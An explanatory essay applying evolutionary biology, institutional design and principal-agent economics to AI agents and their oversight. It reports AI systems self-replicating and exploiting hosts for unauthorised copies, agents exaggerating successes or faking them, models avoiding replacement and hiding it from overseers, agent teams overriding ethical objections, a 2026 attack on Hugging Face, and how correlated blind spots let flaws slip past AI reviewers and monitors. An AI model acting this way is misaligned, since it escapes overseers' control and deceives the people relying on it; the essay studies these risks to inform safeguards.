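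In their July response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but say that the abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible. They argue that governments should act before the evidence is conclusive because the stakes are so high.

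Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics, and that excessive caution also does harm, as when countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots even though COVID itself caused far more of them. He also denies that deceptive output from a language model is deception in the biologist's sense, because the model's chances of being copied don't depend on whether it fools anyone. Yet he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he and Simon Friederich had already conceded in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. The remaining dispute is mostly about how soon such reproduction might happen and how bad it would be.

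Boudry has the stronger case about today's models. Even Rainey, who takes the possibility of AI evolution seriously, says current language models persist without descent, since retraining preserves improvements but the systems don't reproduce independently. But Boudry's claim that AI has been under "total domestication" for its whole history is too strong. *Interactive Alignment*, by the economist Sylvain Chassang, notes that reports of the July attack show no sign of agents making full copies of themselves, but many signs of ideas spreading among them. The agent that founded the message board misunderstood how the scorer worked, and its successor accepted the mistake along with the rest of the founder's research, without any human selecting that belief to be copied.

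A dispute about how close AI is to evolving would be easier to settle with an agreed way to measure it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking each system for five properties:

- It can replicate or start new instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or other modifications persist and pass to later versions.
- Something varies them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).
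- Some pressure, such as rewards, market success or evasion of controls, favours certain variants.
- It has access to an environment, such as a browser or rented computers, in which it can act.

This would classify the Darwin Gödel Machine and a long-running agent with its own cloud account differently, though people might call both "self-improving".

### How fast a variant spreads

Suppose people share a template for an AI agent, with a prompt, some tools and stored notes. One per cent of the copies in use have a variant, perhaps a note that leads the agent to exaggerate its successes, and users copy these 10% more often than ordinary ones in each cycle. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per cycle. The variant makes up half the population after n cycles, when 1.1ⁿ = 99. This gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 cycles, which is about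 seven weeks if each cycle takes a day.

Now suppose the developer looks for the variant at each release, every twelve cycles. By the first release the variant has reached only about 3% of the population, and the developer can eliminate it by removing every copy. Twelve cycles multiply the ratio by 3.1, so even if some copies survive, the variant declines in the long run as long as the developer removes more than 68% of them at each release. With a release every 24 cycles, the developer has to remove about 90%.

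The calculation above makes control look easier than Müller and colleagues think it is, because it assumes that every copy of the variant is equally easy to find. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports their view that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". They argue that partial control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one in a hundred copies of the variant has a further change that the developer's test can't detect. These copies start as 0.01% of the population, survive every release, and reach half of it after about 97 cycles. The developer has gained about 48 cycles, which help only if it uses them to find a better test.

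Boudry expects this sort of race if AI systems ever start to reproduce in the wild. He compares it to the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. That precedent is somewhat reassuring, but people write most viruses and have to think of each new trick. An AI agent that could find its own tricks would give defenders less time to respond.

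### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey and Hochberg (2025) consider the egalitarian case in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, arguing that people and AI systems may come to depend on each other so much that selection acts on the combination. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) summarises the possible division of labour, in which humans would provide reproduction and energy and AI would be the informational hub.

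Dependence alone wouldn't be enough, since people have long depended on tools. The combination of humans and AI would also have to reproduce as a unit. Rainey gives the example of a society that provides each child with an AI system derived from those the child's parents used. Families would then pass on human and AI traits together, and selection could favour combinations that left more descendants. He warns that the partner that begins such a transition may not end up in charge. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes, and humans could likewise become essential but subordinate.

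Rainey calls this analysis speculative, and the version with families would also be slow, because human generations take decades and developers replace models within months. His example of businesses seems more pressing. Firms compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring that resemble them. If an AI system held a firm's routines and knowledge, the firm's owners could copy the system to a new site and recruit people to work with it. Competition would then favour the systems that produced the most successful new firms, and those firms would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the system. This could happen without anyone agreeing to merge with AI, and it would make staff less able to correct the system they work for.

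### Is a misbehaving agent like a cancer cell?

Cancer begins with mutations that arise during an animal's life. Some let a cell multiply faster than its neighbours, and its descendants acquire more mutations and compete in turn. The immune system can sometimes stop this because the mutant cells differ from healthy ones.

The cancer analogy fails when the defect is in a model's weights. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so copies don't mutate, and a defect left by training is in every copy from the start. It resembles an inherited disorder more than a tumour. If an overseer shuts down an instance that misbehaves because of the defect, the replacement will have it too. A monitor that looks for unusual instances may find nothing, since all of them are abnormal in the same way, and inspectors that run on the same weights may also miss the defect. The right remedy is to repair or withdraw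 the weights. Developers can do this at once for every copy they host, whereas no doctor can correct a gene in every cell of an adult. But developers can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

The analogy works better for whatever can change after training. An agent's memory grows as it works, users edit prompts, and companies fine-tune models. An agent that runs for weeks might record a harmful lesson, such as a way round a security check. If no other agent reads its notes, the lesson disappears when someone deletes them, just as most tumours die with the animal. But Rainey describes cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that spread from one animal to another and have outlived their first hosts by many generations. The equivalent for AI agents is text that passes from one agent to another.

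Chassang compares such text to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, sometimes across species, and that often carry resistance to antibiotics. Agents that run on different models can likewise pick up a trick from a shared file. Low doses of an antibiotic can breed resistance, and he argues that repeatedly testing agents against weak safeguards, without containing them, may similarly teach them to get past stronger ones. When a rogue agent is shut down, he says, someone also has to trace the files it made or used and put them out of reach of other agents. Chassang would regulate experiments that deliberately look for ways around safeguards, as governments regulate risky work on microbes. He also suggests keeping some of the most capable models out of wide use, as doctors do with reserve antibiotics, so that rogue agents can't adapt in advance to the models that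 may be needed to stop them.

Limits on replication transfer best, because they don't require anyone to tell good copies from bad ones. In Koonin's simulation, a rule that tied replication to cell division was enough to eliminate the parasites, without any immune system. In software, people have to build the limit, and they should put it outside the agent, because an agent that can edit its own files might remove a counter stored there. Rana and Singh suggest suitable rules: agents shouldn't be able to obtain cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision, each variant should have a digital signature that its developer can revoke, and developers should record which version came from which. The counterpart of cell death is an instance that stops by default when its task is over. Much less is lost than in biology, since the owner can always start another.

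### Policing by other agents

The honeybee's solution, peer enforcement, is harder to apply to AI systems. Chassang tested it in *Interactive Alignment* with a simulated economy of 100 farms, all run by agents that used the same language model. Half the farms grew barley and half grew hops, and a farm of each kind had to agree to trade before either could make beer. Each then decided how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In each of the 100 rounds, 40 farms closed, and the farms that had invested most were most likely to take over the empty places and pass on their written principles. The agents also revised their principles after each round.

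Chassang tried four sets of principles, with ten runs of each, and all the farms in a run began with the same set. Every set required the agents to send at least half of their beer to humans, although the last allowed them to send less when a trading partner had made no commitment to share.

| Starting rule on trade | Share of beer sent to humans | Units sent to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
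| Accept any partner | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Refuse partners who don't commit to sharing | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| The same, but less strict when sharing is rare | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Enforcement clearly helped, but the effect didn't last. Under the first three sets of principles, farms were sending humans only about 6% of their beer by the last twenty rounds. Few agents became openly selfish. Their principles often still mentioned humans, but the commitments grew weaker and more conditional, or were replaced by advice about growth and seeds.

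A simpler version of the model, with two types of farm, shows why strict enforcement is fragile. Enforcers send half their beer to humans and trade only with one another, while selfish farms keep everything. If a fraction u of farms is selfish, a selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability u and invests all its beer. An enforcer finds one with probability 1 − u and invests half. Enforcers therefore grow faster only if (1 − u)/2 is greater than u, which requires u to be below a third. Selfish farms can thus take over with just over a third of the population, while enforcers need more than two thirds to win it back. Even if mutations are equally likely in both directions, and rare, a population of just ten farms would be made up of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time in the long run. The fourth set of principles did better because its enforcers gave up less when they were losing,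 though sharing still declined under it.

Bees don't face quite this problem, because policing benefits both the workers that do it and the colony. A worker that eats a half-sister's egg favours closer relatives, and a colony whose workers spend their time on shared brood can raise more of it. Beer sent to humans does nothing for the farms, as Chassang points out, so sending it slows the growth of even a population made up entirely of enforcers. Agents could become very good at policing one another and still neglect people. In the simulation, the habit of refusing trades outlasted the habit of sharing, and in the July attack, agents vetoed one another's plans but none alerted a human.

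Chassang's results don't show how quickly the same changes would happen in real systems. He set high rates of closure and rewriting to make the simulation feasible, and he assumed that agents could read one another's principles, which would be hard to verify in practice. The difference from bees doesn't depend on those choices, though. It means that peer policing can work among AI agents only if designers make an agent's chances of being copied depend on how well it serves people. Nobody in the simulated economy could control which agents were copied, because farms expanded by investing their own beer. As long as people decide which agents to copy, a selfish agent has to fool them to gain an advantage, and they have a reason to check for deception.

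## Can AI agents check one another as auditors and branches of government do?

Checking AI agents for deception takes a lot of work, and there may soon be far more agents than people to check them. AI agents could check other AI agents, much as auditors check a company's accounts and courts check ministers.

Evans and colleagues argue that AI agents should check one another on a very large scale. Developers now align models partly by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They say that human societies rely less on each person's virtue than on lasting institutions such as courts, markets and bureaucracies, so AI agents will need digital equivalents. A courtroom, for example, has well-defined roles for the judge, attorneys and jury, and it functions no matter who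 fills them. Under their proposal, governments would run AI systems with values such as equity or due process to check the systems that companies and other branches of government use. People would fill some of the roles, and no intelligence, human or artificial, would regulate itself.

AI auditors wouldn't have to be very good to be worth having. The alternative that Evans and colleagues describe is a financial regulator that hires business-school graduates with spreadsheets to catch any collusion between trading firms' AI systems.

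They cite Federalist 51, a 1788 essay supporting the proposed United States constitution, usually credited to James Madison. Madison didn't expect officials to be virtuous. He argued that each branch of government needs the power to resist the others, and its members need a personal motive to use it, so that ambitious officials will defend the rights of their office. He also wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others.

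Separate powers and interests are not enough if the checker can't see what is wrong. A second auditor helps only if it sometimes catches what the first misses. Madison had little reason to worry that officials would all miss the same things, since no two have the same mind.

AI agents don't meet these conditions automatically. An instance has no office to lose, although a developer can give two instances opposed goals. If one company trains the models for every branch, it has in effect appointed all the officials, and it can change them all by retraining. Separate roles also give less protection than they seem to. Evans and colleagues write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill its role, but this is true of a human court partly because a different person fills each role. If the same model is the judge, both attorneys and the jury, and it misunderstands a law, the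 mistake may go unnoticed throughout the trial.

### Five reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose five AI agents review all the code a company writes, and any one of them can block it. Each agent misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss a given fault is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose the reviewers are copies, and half of the faults each one misses fall in a blind spot they all share. Each reviewer misses 10% of faults, so the blind spot lets 5% past all five. Each also misses about 5.3% of the other faults, but the chance that all five miss any given one of those is less than one in a million. Together they miss about 5% of faults, 5,000 times as many as five independent reviewers would. The company's records would look much the same in both cases, with five approvals for each piece of code that passed.

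Most of the benefit comes from the second copy, which reduces the share of missed faults from 10% to about 5.3%. The next three reduce it to 5.0%, and adding more copies cannot reduce it further. Replacing one of the five with a reviewer whose misses are independent of the others' cuts the share to 0.5%. Even a reviewer that missed 30% of faults would cut it to 1.5% if its misses were independent.

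### How often models make the same mistakes

The share of one half in this example is invented, but researchers have measured how often real models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more errors in common. Accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no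 public connection between them.

Correlated judgment also weakens appeals, because a person whom one model wrongly rejects may be rejected by the next as well. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably weak, but a good candidate whom the models misjudged had little chance of finding an employer whose model disagreed.

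A panel's effective votes are the number of independent judges whose average error would be as variable as the panel's. A standard formula gives this number as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges on the panel and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models, from seven families, that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, effective votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would have more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, effective votes.

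All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But Kohli found the same problem on a test with fixed answers, where the panel had 2.0 effective votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped very little, and having the models reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

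Human reviewers aren't independent either. Auditors who went to the same business school, for example, share blind spots. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on these kinds of questions. The estimate is rough because it comes from sampling pooled answers rather than following individual annotators, but it suggests that people and models differ only in degree.

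### Do judges from different companies help?

Evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check product labels for online shops, and found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel of 21 judges outperformed each of its members, though it had only about 2.6 effective votes. Kohli, however, found no benefit from using one judge per family, and in each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

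Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested more recent models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Their judges picked the better of two responses, and the table shows the results for 400 pairs. The five open-weight models in the test (models whose weights anyone can download) were small.

| Panel | Judges | Effective votes | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
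| Gemini models | 3 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 6 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from rival companies were each right more than 90% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Leading models from different companies had errors about as similar as those of the three Gemini models. Leading models' errors were much less similar to those of small models, with an average correlation of 0.07.

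Hossain and colleagues don't know why the leading models tend to fail on the same pairs. They adjusted for how hard each pair was for the small models, and the correlation hardly changed. Mistakes in the answer key may be part of the explanation, since the best judges would all be marked wrong for disagreeing with an incorrect label, which would make them look more alike than they are. Even so, the result suggests that models from three different companies may not give three independent opinions.

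More independence doesn't always make a vote more accurate. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, but this mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the three models from rival companies. On a second set of examples, about harmful responses, the mixed panel did best. A weak judge can notice what the strong ones miss, but the majority may outvote it when it is right as well as when it is wrong.

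*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an extreme example. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, but a person who saw only the answers couldn't have known which model to believe. A lone dissenter is useful if it can produce evidence, such as the text of the statute or a test that the code fails. The five reviewers in the earlier example had an advantage because any one of them could stop the work by objecting. But such a rule also lets every false alarm stop the work, unless someone can quickly check whether an objection is correct.

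### Reviewers inside an AI organisation

Even a reviewer that notices a problem may not do anything about it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave twelve tasks to single agents and to teams of agents that ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks, the AI acted as a business consultancy for a client whose problem resembled one that had got a real company or person into trouble with a US federal agency. In the teams, agents with roles such as research director and cost analyst emailed one another and produced a proposal. The other two tasks were to write software, one program to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views, and another to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.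 A manager agent divided up the programming, and the programmers asked one another to approve their work.

On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics. A language model graded the consultancy proposals against principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and single agents scored 2.9 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents also refused more tasks, and refusals received high ethics scores, but a gap of 2.3 points remained after Shen and colleagues excluded the refusals. In a blinded check, people rated 74 of the proposals and gave single agents an average score of 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

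One client was a bank that wanted to raise its profits from lending by 25%. Its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minority communities, who tended to refinance their loans or pay late. A single agent refused to target them and instead suggested clearer loans and financial education. A team of agents proposed concentrating on zip codes where households earned less than $45,000. When some members raised ethical concerns, the team added a plan to keep records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

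Each kind of team lacked something Madison thought a check needs. In the consultancy, agents that objected had no power to block a proposal. Their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, reviewers could reject work but had no particular motive to, and they tended to run the existing tests and approve. One reviewer approved a programmer's method that maximised misinformation without comment, although the reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm for the same product.

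Dividing up the work caused part of the problem. Consultancy agents with a broad role raised concerns, while agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics at all. Single agents saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics. Separating powers among AI agents therefore has a drawback, because it also separates information. Each agent may follow its instructions correctly while nobody is responsible for the result. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful, since each can assume that ethics is someone else's job. If so, adding a reviewer would sometimes make the work worse. However, they infer this from transcripts and didn't test it separately.

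The ethical gap between single agents and teams depends on the model and the task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy task and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the news task, both single agents and teams behaved more ethically with the newer model, but the gap stayed at 0.14. The two GPT models in the study showed the gap in only some scenarios. The organisation's structure mattered less than the model. Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents, and the shape of the hierarchy made little difference.

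All these teams were cooperating on a shared goal, so the study is better evidence about colleagues who review one another than about rival branches of government. An agent whose only job was to find faults, and which could block a proposal, might have done better. But its designers would have to give it that job and the veto, and stop it from objecting to everything.

### Törnberg's seven principles

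Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, agrees with much of the case for institutions but is more cautious about borrowing them. Agents may lack the lasting identities and reputations that human institutions often rely on, and may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. He therefore treats theories of human institutions as only a starting point, and draws seven principles from them for people to test:

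- Agents that benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it.
- Those with authority should record and justify their decisions, and others should be able to appeal.
- Tasks that need different standards should be separate, such as judging whether a finding is sound and judging whether it is important.
- Reviewers should have different approaches and reach their judgments independently.
- Criticism should continue after a decision and lead to corrections.
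- People should set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents should choose the methods.
- People should monitor how the rules work in practice and revise them.

Törnberg's main example is scientific publishing by AI agents. Under the first principle, an agent's operator would earn credits when the agent reviews other agents' papers and spend them when it submits its own. He expects some agents to collect credits by writing superficial reviews or colluding, so he would have others review the reviews.

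The fourth principle addresses the problem of the five reviewers. Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. The journal would record which model each reviewer ran on, and each would submit its assessment before seeing the others'. The last rule is easy to apply and clearly sensible, since it stops one reviewer's mistake from spreading to the rest. The results of Kohli and of Hossain and colleagues suggest that using different model families will help less than he hopes. Using different operators also helps because a reviewer's operator may gain nothing from approving the paper. This provides something like Madison's separate interests, even when the reviewers make similar errors. It isn't a guarantee, as agents on two different models joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but those agents all worked for the same company.

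Measuring how independent reviewers are would be safer than inferring it from their names. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers, which can show how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. A software company could plant known faults in its code and count how many get past all its reviewers. This test would only detect blind spots for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, but it would quickly distinguish a panel that misses 1 fault in 100,000 from one that misses 1 in 20.

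Törnberg's most useful suggestion is to run experiments. Researchers can give matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources, change one rule, and compare the results. Nobody can compare two constitutions this way, with the same country and the same citizens. Researchers could test, for example, whether reviewers catch more planted errors when they judge separately or after a discussion. Copying agents does great harm to a panel's independence, but it makes these comparisons easier.

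Törnberg would measure what a population of agents achieves separately from whether it keeps to the goals that people set, since a rule might improve one and harm the other. No experiment can show that the goals are legitimate. The findings may go out of date quickly, as the change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 shows, so an institution would have to repeat its tests whenever it adopted a new model. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that follows several of his principles. He presents it as an illustration and doesn't yet report whether its rules work.

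### Checks that work even between copies

Much of an auditor's work depends on looking at different evidence and doesn't require a different kind of mind. Suppose an agent reads an email that appears to come from a supplier and gives a new bank account, and the agent proposes to pay an invoice into that account. A second instance of the same model may find the email just as convincing. But if the second instance sees only the proposed payment and the supplier's original contract, it will notice that the account numbers differ.

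Permissions help in a similar way. The firm could let one agent add bank accounts and another make payments, with neither able to do both. A fraudster would then have to fool two instances that receive different messages. A spending limit in the bank's own software is stronger still. As long as no agent can change it, the limit holds even if every agent has the same flaw.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude draws a boundary of this sort between copies. When one instance directs others, they treat its messages as instructions, while it treats their replies as information, not instructions. Two instances may also negotiate with each other for different people, each representing only its own side. But copies with separate roles, or even opposed interests, still share any flaw in the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, so it wants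 people to be able to find and correct such problems and asks Claude not to undermine that ability.

Dividing power among AI agents therefore restrains it only if people build in the missing conditions. Adding more copies of the same model as reviewers stops making a decision safer after the first two or three, unless the extra copies see something new. How much this matters depends on the kind of check, as two government examples from Evans and colleagues show. A labour department's AI that audits a hiring algorithm for bias can compare the rejection rates of different groups. This requires the firm's records and the legal power to demand them, but it hardly matters which model does the arithmetic. A court's AI that decides whether another branch's risk assessments meet constitutional standards has to rely much more on judgment. If it runs on the same model as the other branch's system,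 its approval adds little evidence that the assessments are sound.

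## Do the remedies for disloyal employees work on AI agents?

Employers rarely keep employees loyal just by checking their work. They also pay for good results and dismiss people who don't deliver. Economists study these remedies as answers to the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. The agent may hide what it does, as when an employee looks busy but achieves little, or what it is like, as when an applicant exaggerates their skills to get the job.

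### What a bonus costs

Suppose an owner hires an agent for a task that either succeeds or fails. Making an effort raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, but for the agent it is as bad as losing 1 unit of pay. The owner sees only the result. A fixed wage gives the agent no reason to make the effort, so the owner offers a bonus, b, for success. The agent can now expect 0.9b − 1 if it makes the effort and 0.5b if it doesn't. The effort is worthwhile only if 0.4b is at least 1, so the bonus must be at least 2.5.

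With a bonus of 2.5, the owner pays 0.9 × 2.5, or 2.25, on average. The effort costs the agent only 1, so it keeps a surplus of 1.25, which economists call an agency rent. The owner can't bargain this surplus away, because an agent with a smaller bonus would accept it and coast. (The calculation assumes that the owner can't fine the agent for failing, and that the agent would otherwise earn nothing.)

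The surplus also prevents some useful effort. If success is worth 4 to the owner, the effort adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, more than the 1 it costs the agent. But the owner would have to pay 2.25 to get it, so it is better for the owner to offer no bonus and accept coasting. The bonus makes sense only if success is worth more than about 5.6 to the owner.

Monitoring reduces the bonus needed to keep an agent from coasting. Suppose the owner catches half of all coasting and withholds the bonus in those cases. A coasting agent now expects only 0.25b, so a bonus of about 1.54 is enough, and the agent's surplus falls to about 0.38. If the owner caught every case, the surplus would disappear. But the threat of dismissal depends on that surplus, because an agent that only breaks even loses nothing when the job ends. An agent that earns 1.25 more than its effort costs on each task has a reason to keep the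 job.

### Does an AI agent need a bonus?

Each number in this example stands for something an employee cares about, and most of them have no obvious equivalent for an AI agent.

Dislike of effort is the clearest difference between employees and AI agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) observes that most people dislike work, whereas designers can at least aim to give AI agents reward functions that leave them no reason to shirk. If an agent has no aversion to effort, it doesn't need a bonus to work hard, and the surplus disappears.

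But an agent can neglect its task for reasons other than laziness. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked extremely hard, but at finding out about the scorer. For an AI agent, the cost in the example is best understood as whatever the agent gives up, by the standards it learned in training, when it does what its principal wants. This cost may be zero for most tasks and large for a few, and nobody sets it deliberately.

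Training an AI agent with rewards is more like raising a child than paying an employee a bonus. Training changes the model itself, so the behaviour continues after the rewards stop. An employee who earns a bonus still has the same desires afterwards, and may well put in less effort once the bonuses stop.

An AI agent could in principle keep surplus computing time and use it for its own purposes. An instance that ends with its task can't save anything for later, but one with lasting memory and its own cloud account perhaps could.

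*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) considers whether developers should give agents the self-interest they lack. It quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer might train an agent to care about money so that bonuses and fines would work, but the agent would then have a reason to take money from anyone, including a seller who offers a secret commission. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, objects that this would create the very conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to solve. The threat of dismissal has the same drawback. An agent that cared about keeping its job would behave well to avoid being shut down, but it would also have a reason to resist a shutdown.

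Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A customer-service agent that invents a refund policy may not know the real one, and a bonus wouldn't help. This describes many everyday failures well, but it will matter less as agents become more capable. It doesn't describe the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were competent.

Phelps is more optimistic about incentives. In *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, he argues that people should treat alignment as a problem of incentive design, and points to online marketplaces that already do so. On one of them, Bittensor, providers of AI models stake digital tokens and can lose them if others judge the models' answers to be poor. Phelps acknowledges that most such rewards and penalties go to the agent's operator or designer. They want money and can change the agent, so the incentive may well work, but it influences them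 rather than the agent. He suggests that operators could also instruct an agent to maximise its own tokens, which would bring back Oliver's problem.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) defends the economists' approach on different grounds. It cites experiments in which language models pursued goals that nobody had given them, such as avoiding replacement, and hid this from the people overseeing them. When one AI agent supervises others, each subordinate also sees files and messages that the supervisor doesn't. Conflicting goals and unequal information together create a principal-agent problem.

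This diagnosis is reasonable, but the usual remedies may not work on AI agents. An employer can offer a bonus without knowing much about an employee, because nearly everyone can use money. An AI agent's overseer would first have to discover what the agent wants, and then be willing to provide it. If the agent wants to avoid being replaced, its developer should be especially reluctant to promise that.

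The conclusion that loyalty must be bought therefore fails for AI agents, because it holds only if the agent already wants something for itself that the principal can safely give or withhold. It still holds for the companies that build and run the agents, since they want money as employees do.

### Hanson and Christiano on the size of the losses

Principal-agent theory has also played a part in a dispute about how dangerous advanced AI could be. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a future in which AI systems become very good at achieving whatever people can measure but neglect what people really want. In the second part of his scenario, training also produces systems that try to expand their influence, and these eventually cause a sudden breakdown of human control.

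Robin Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency rents, and replied that economists have not found rents that large. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are more intelligent than any real agent, yet the principal's losses are still modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers to manage the kingdom. He says it is far from obvious that the child would be worse off on average if the available advisers were smarter.

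Christiano replied that he expects AI systems to collect rents of the ordinary size, but he worries that they will collect them for long enough to hold much of the world's wealth and influence. People might be richer than before and still lose control of the future, and a conflict could then make them poorer too. He argued that the child monarch suffers when a neighbouring king acquires much smarter advisers, because keeping up means handing over more and more decisions that the child can't follow. Hanson asked how much an agent can take while doing its job, whereas Christiano worried mainly about what agents would later do with their earnings.

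Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether the economic literature could settle the question. It supports expecting AI agents to earn some agency rents, since their aims differ from people's and people can't watch everything they do. But the models only cover what happens until the task is over. If an employee saves up their wages, buys a gun and shoots their employer, the harm isn't an agency rent and the models don't account for it.

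The theory also doesn't rule out a disaster during the task. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The owner in the bonus example knows that the worst the agent can do is coast, and can always decline to offer a bonus, so the owner's losses are limited. Now suppose the agent can also fake success in a way the owner has never thought of, with no effort and no risk of failure, and that this costs the owner 100. Faking earns the agent 2.5, while honest effort earns it 1.25. The bonus therefore rewards fraud, which the owner didn't intend, and a larger bonus would make fraud more attractive.

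Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, said that such models are easy to write down. He suggested that they get little attention from economists because the result is so immediate. Nobody can use such a model to estimate how likely a real principal is to have overlooked something, which is what people who worry about AI accidents want to know.

Carlier and Davidson also searched extensively for models in which the agent is smarter than the principal, and asked specialists in contract theory, but found only two. Hanson says such models exist and don't show much larger rents, but two papers are weak support for any general claim. Most models also assume that courts can enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson think this is reasonable while AI systems are about as intelligent as people. One of their reasons is that people would stop using agents whose contracts they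 couldn't enforce, but this would protect only people who noticed the problem in time.

Competition between candidates is one reason to expect AI agents to earn less than human ones, but it requires different models. A principal with several candidates can choose the one that needs the smallest bonus. AI agents are easy to copy, so candidates should be plentiful, but copies of one model all need the same bonus, if they need one at all.

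Hanson is right that principal-agent theory doesn't predict greater losses just because agents are more intelligent. But the losses in its models are bounded largely because of assumptions about what the principal knows and can enforce, and Christiano and others doubt those assumptions. The theory therefore gives little support to either Hanson or Christiano.

### Instructions with gaps

A principal who writes a contract will normally overlook something, because nobody can list every circumstance that might arise. Contracts are therefore incomplete, and much of the economics of firms concerns what happens in situations they don't cover. Hadfield and Koh see a close parallel in AI, where designers can't specify a reward for every situation.

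The gaps widen as instructions become more general. Kolt discusses a test of AI, first proposed by the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which sites the agent may use, whether it may hire others, or when it should ask for permission. According to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Kolt quotes, AI systems often choose extreme values for whatever the designer forgot to mention. An agent told only to make a profit may treat customers badly to do so.

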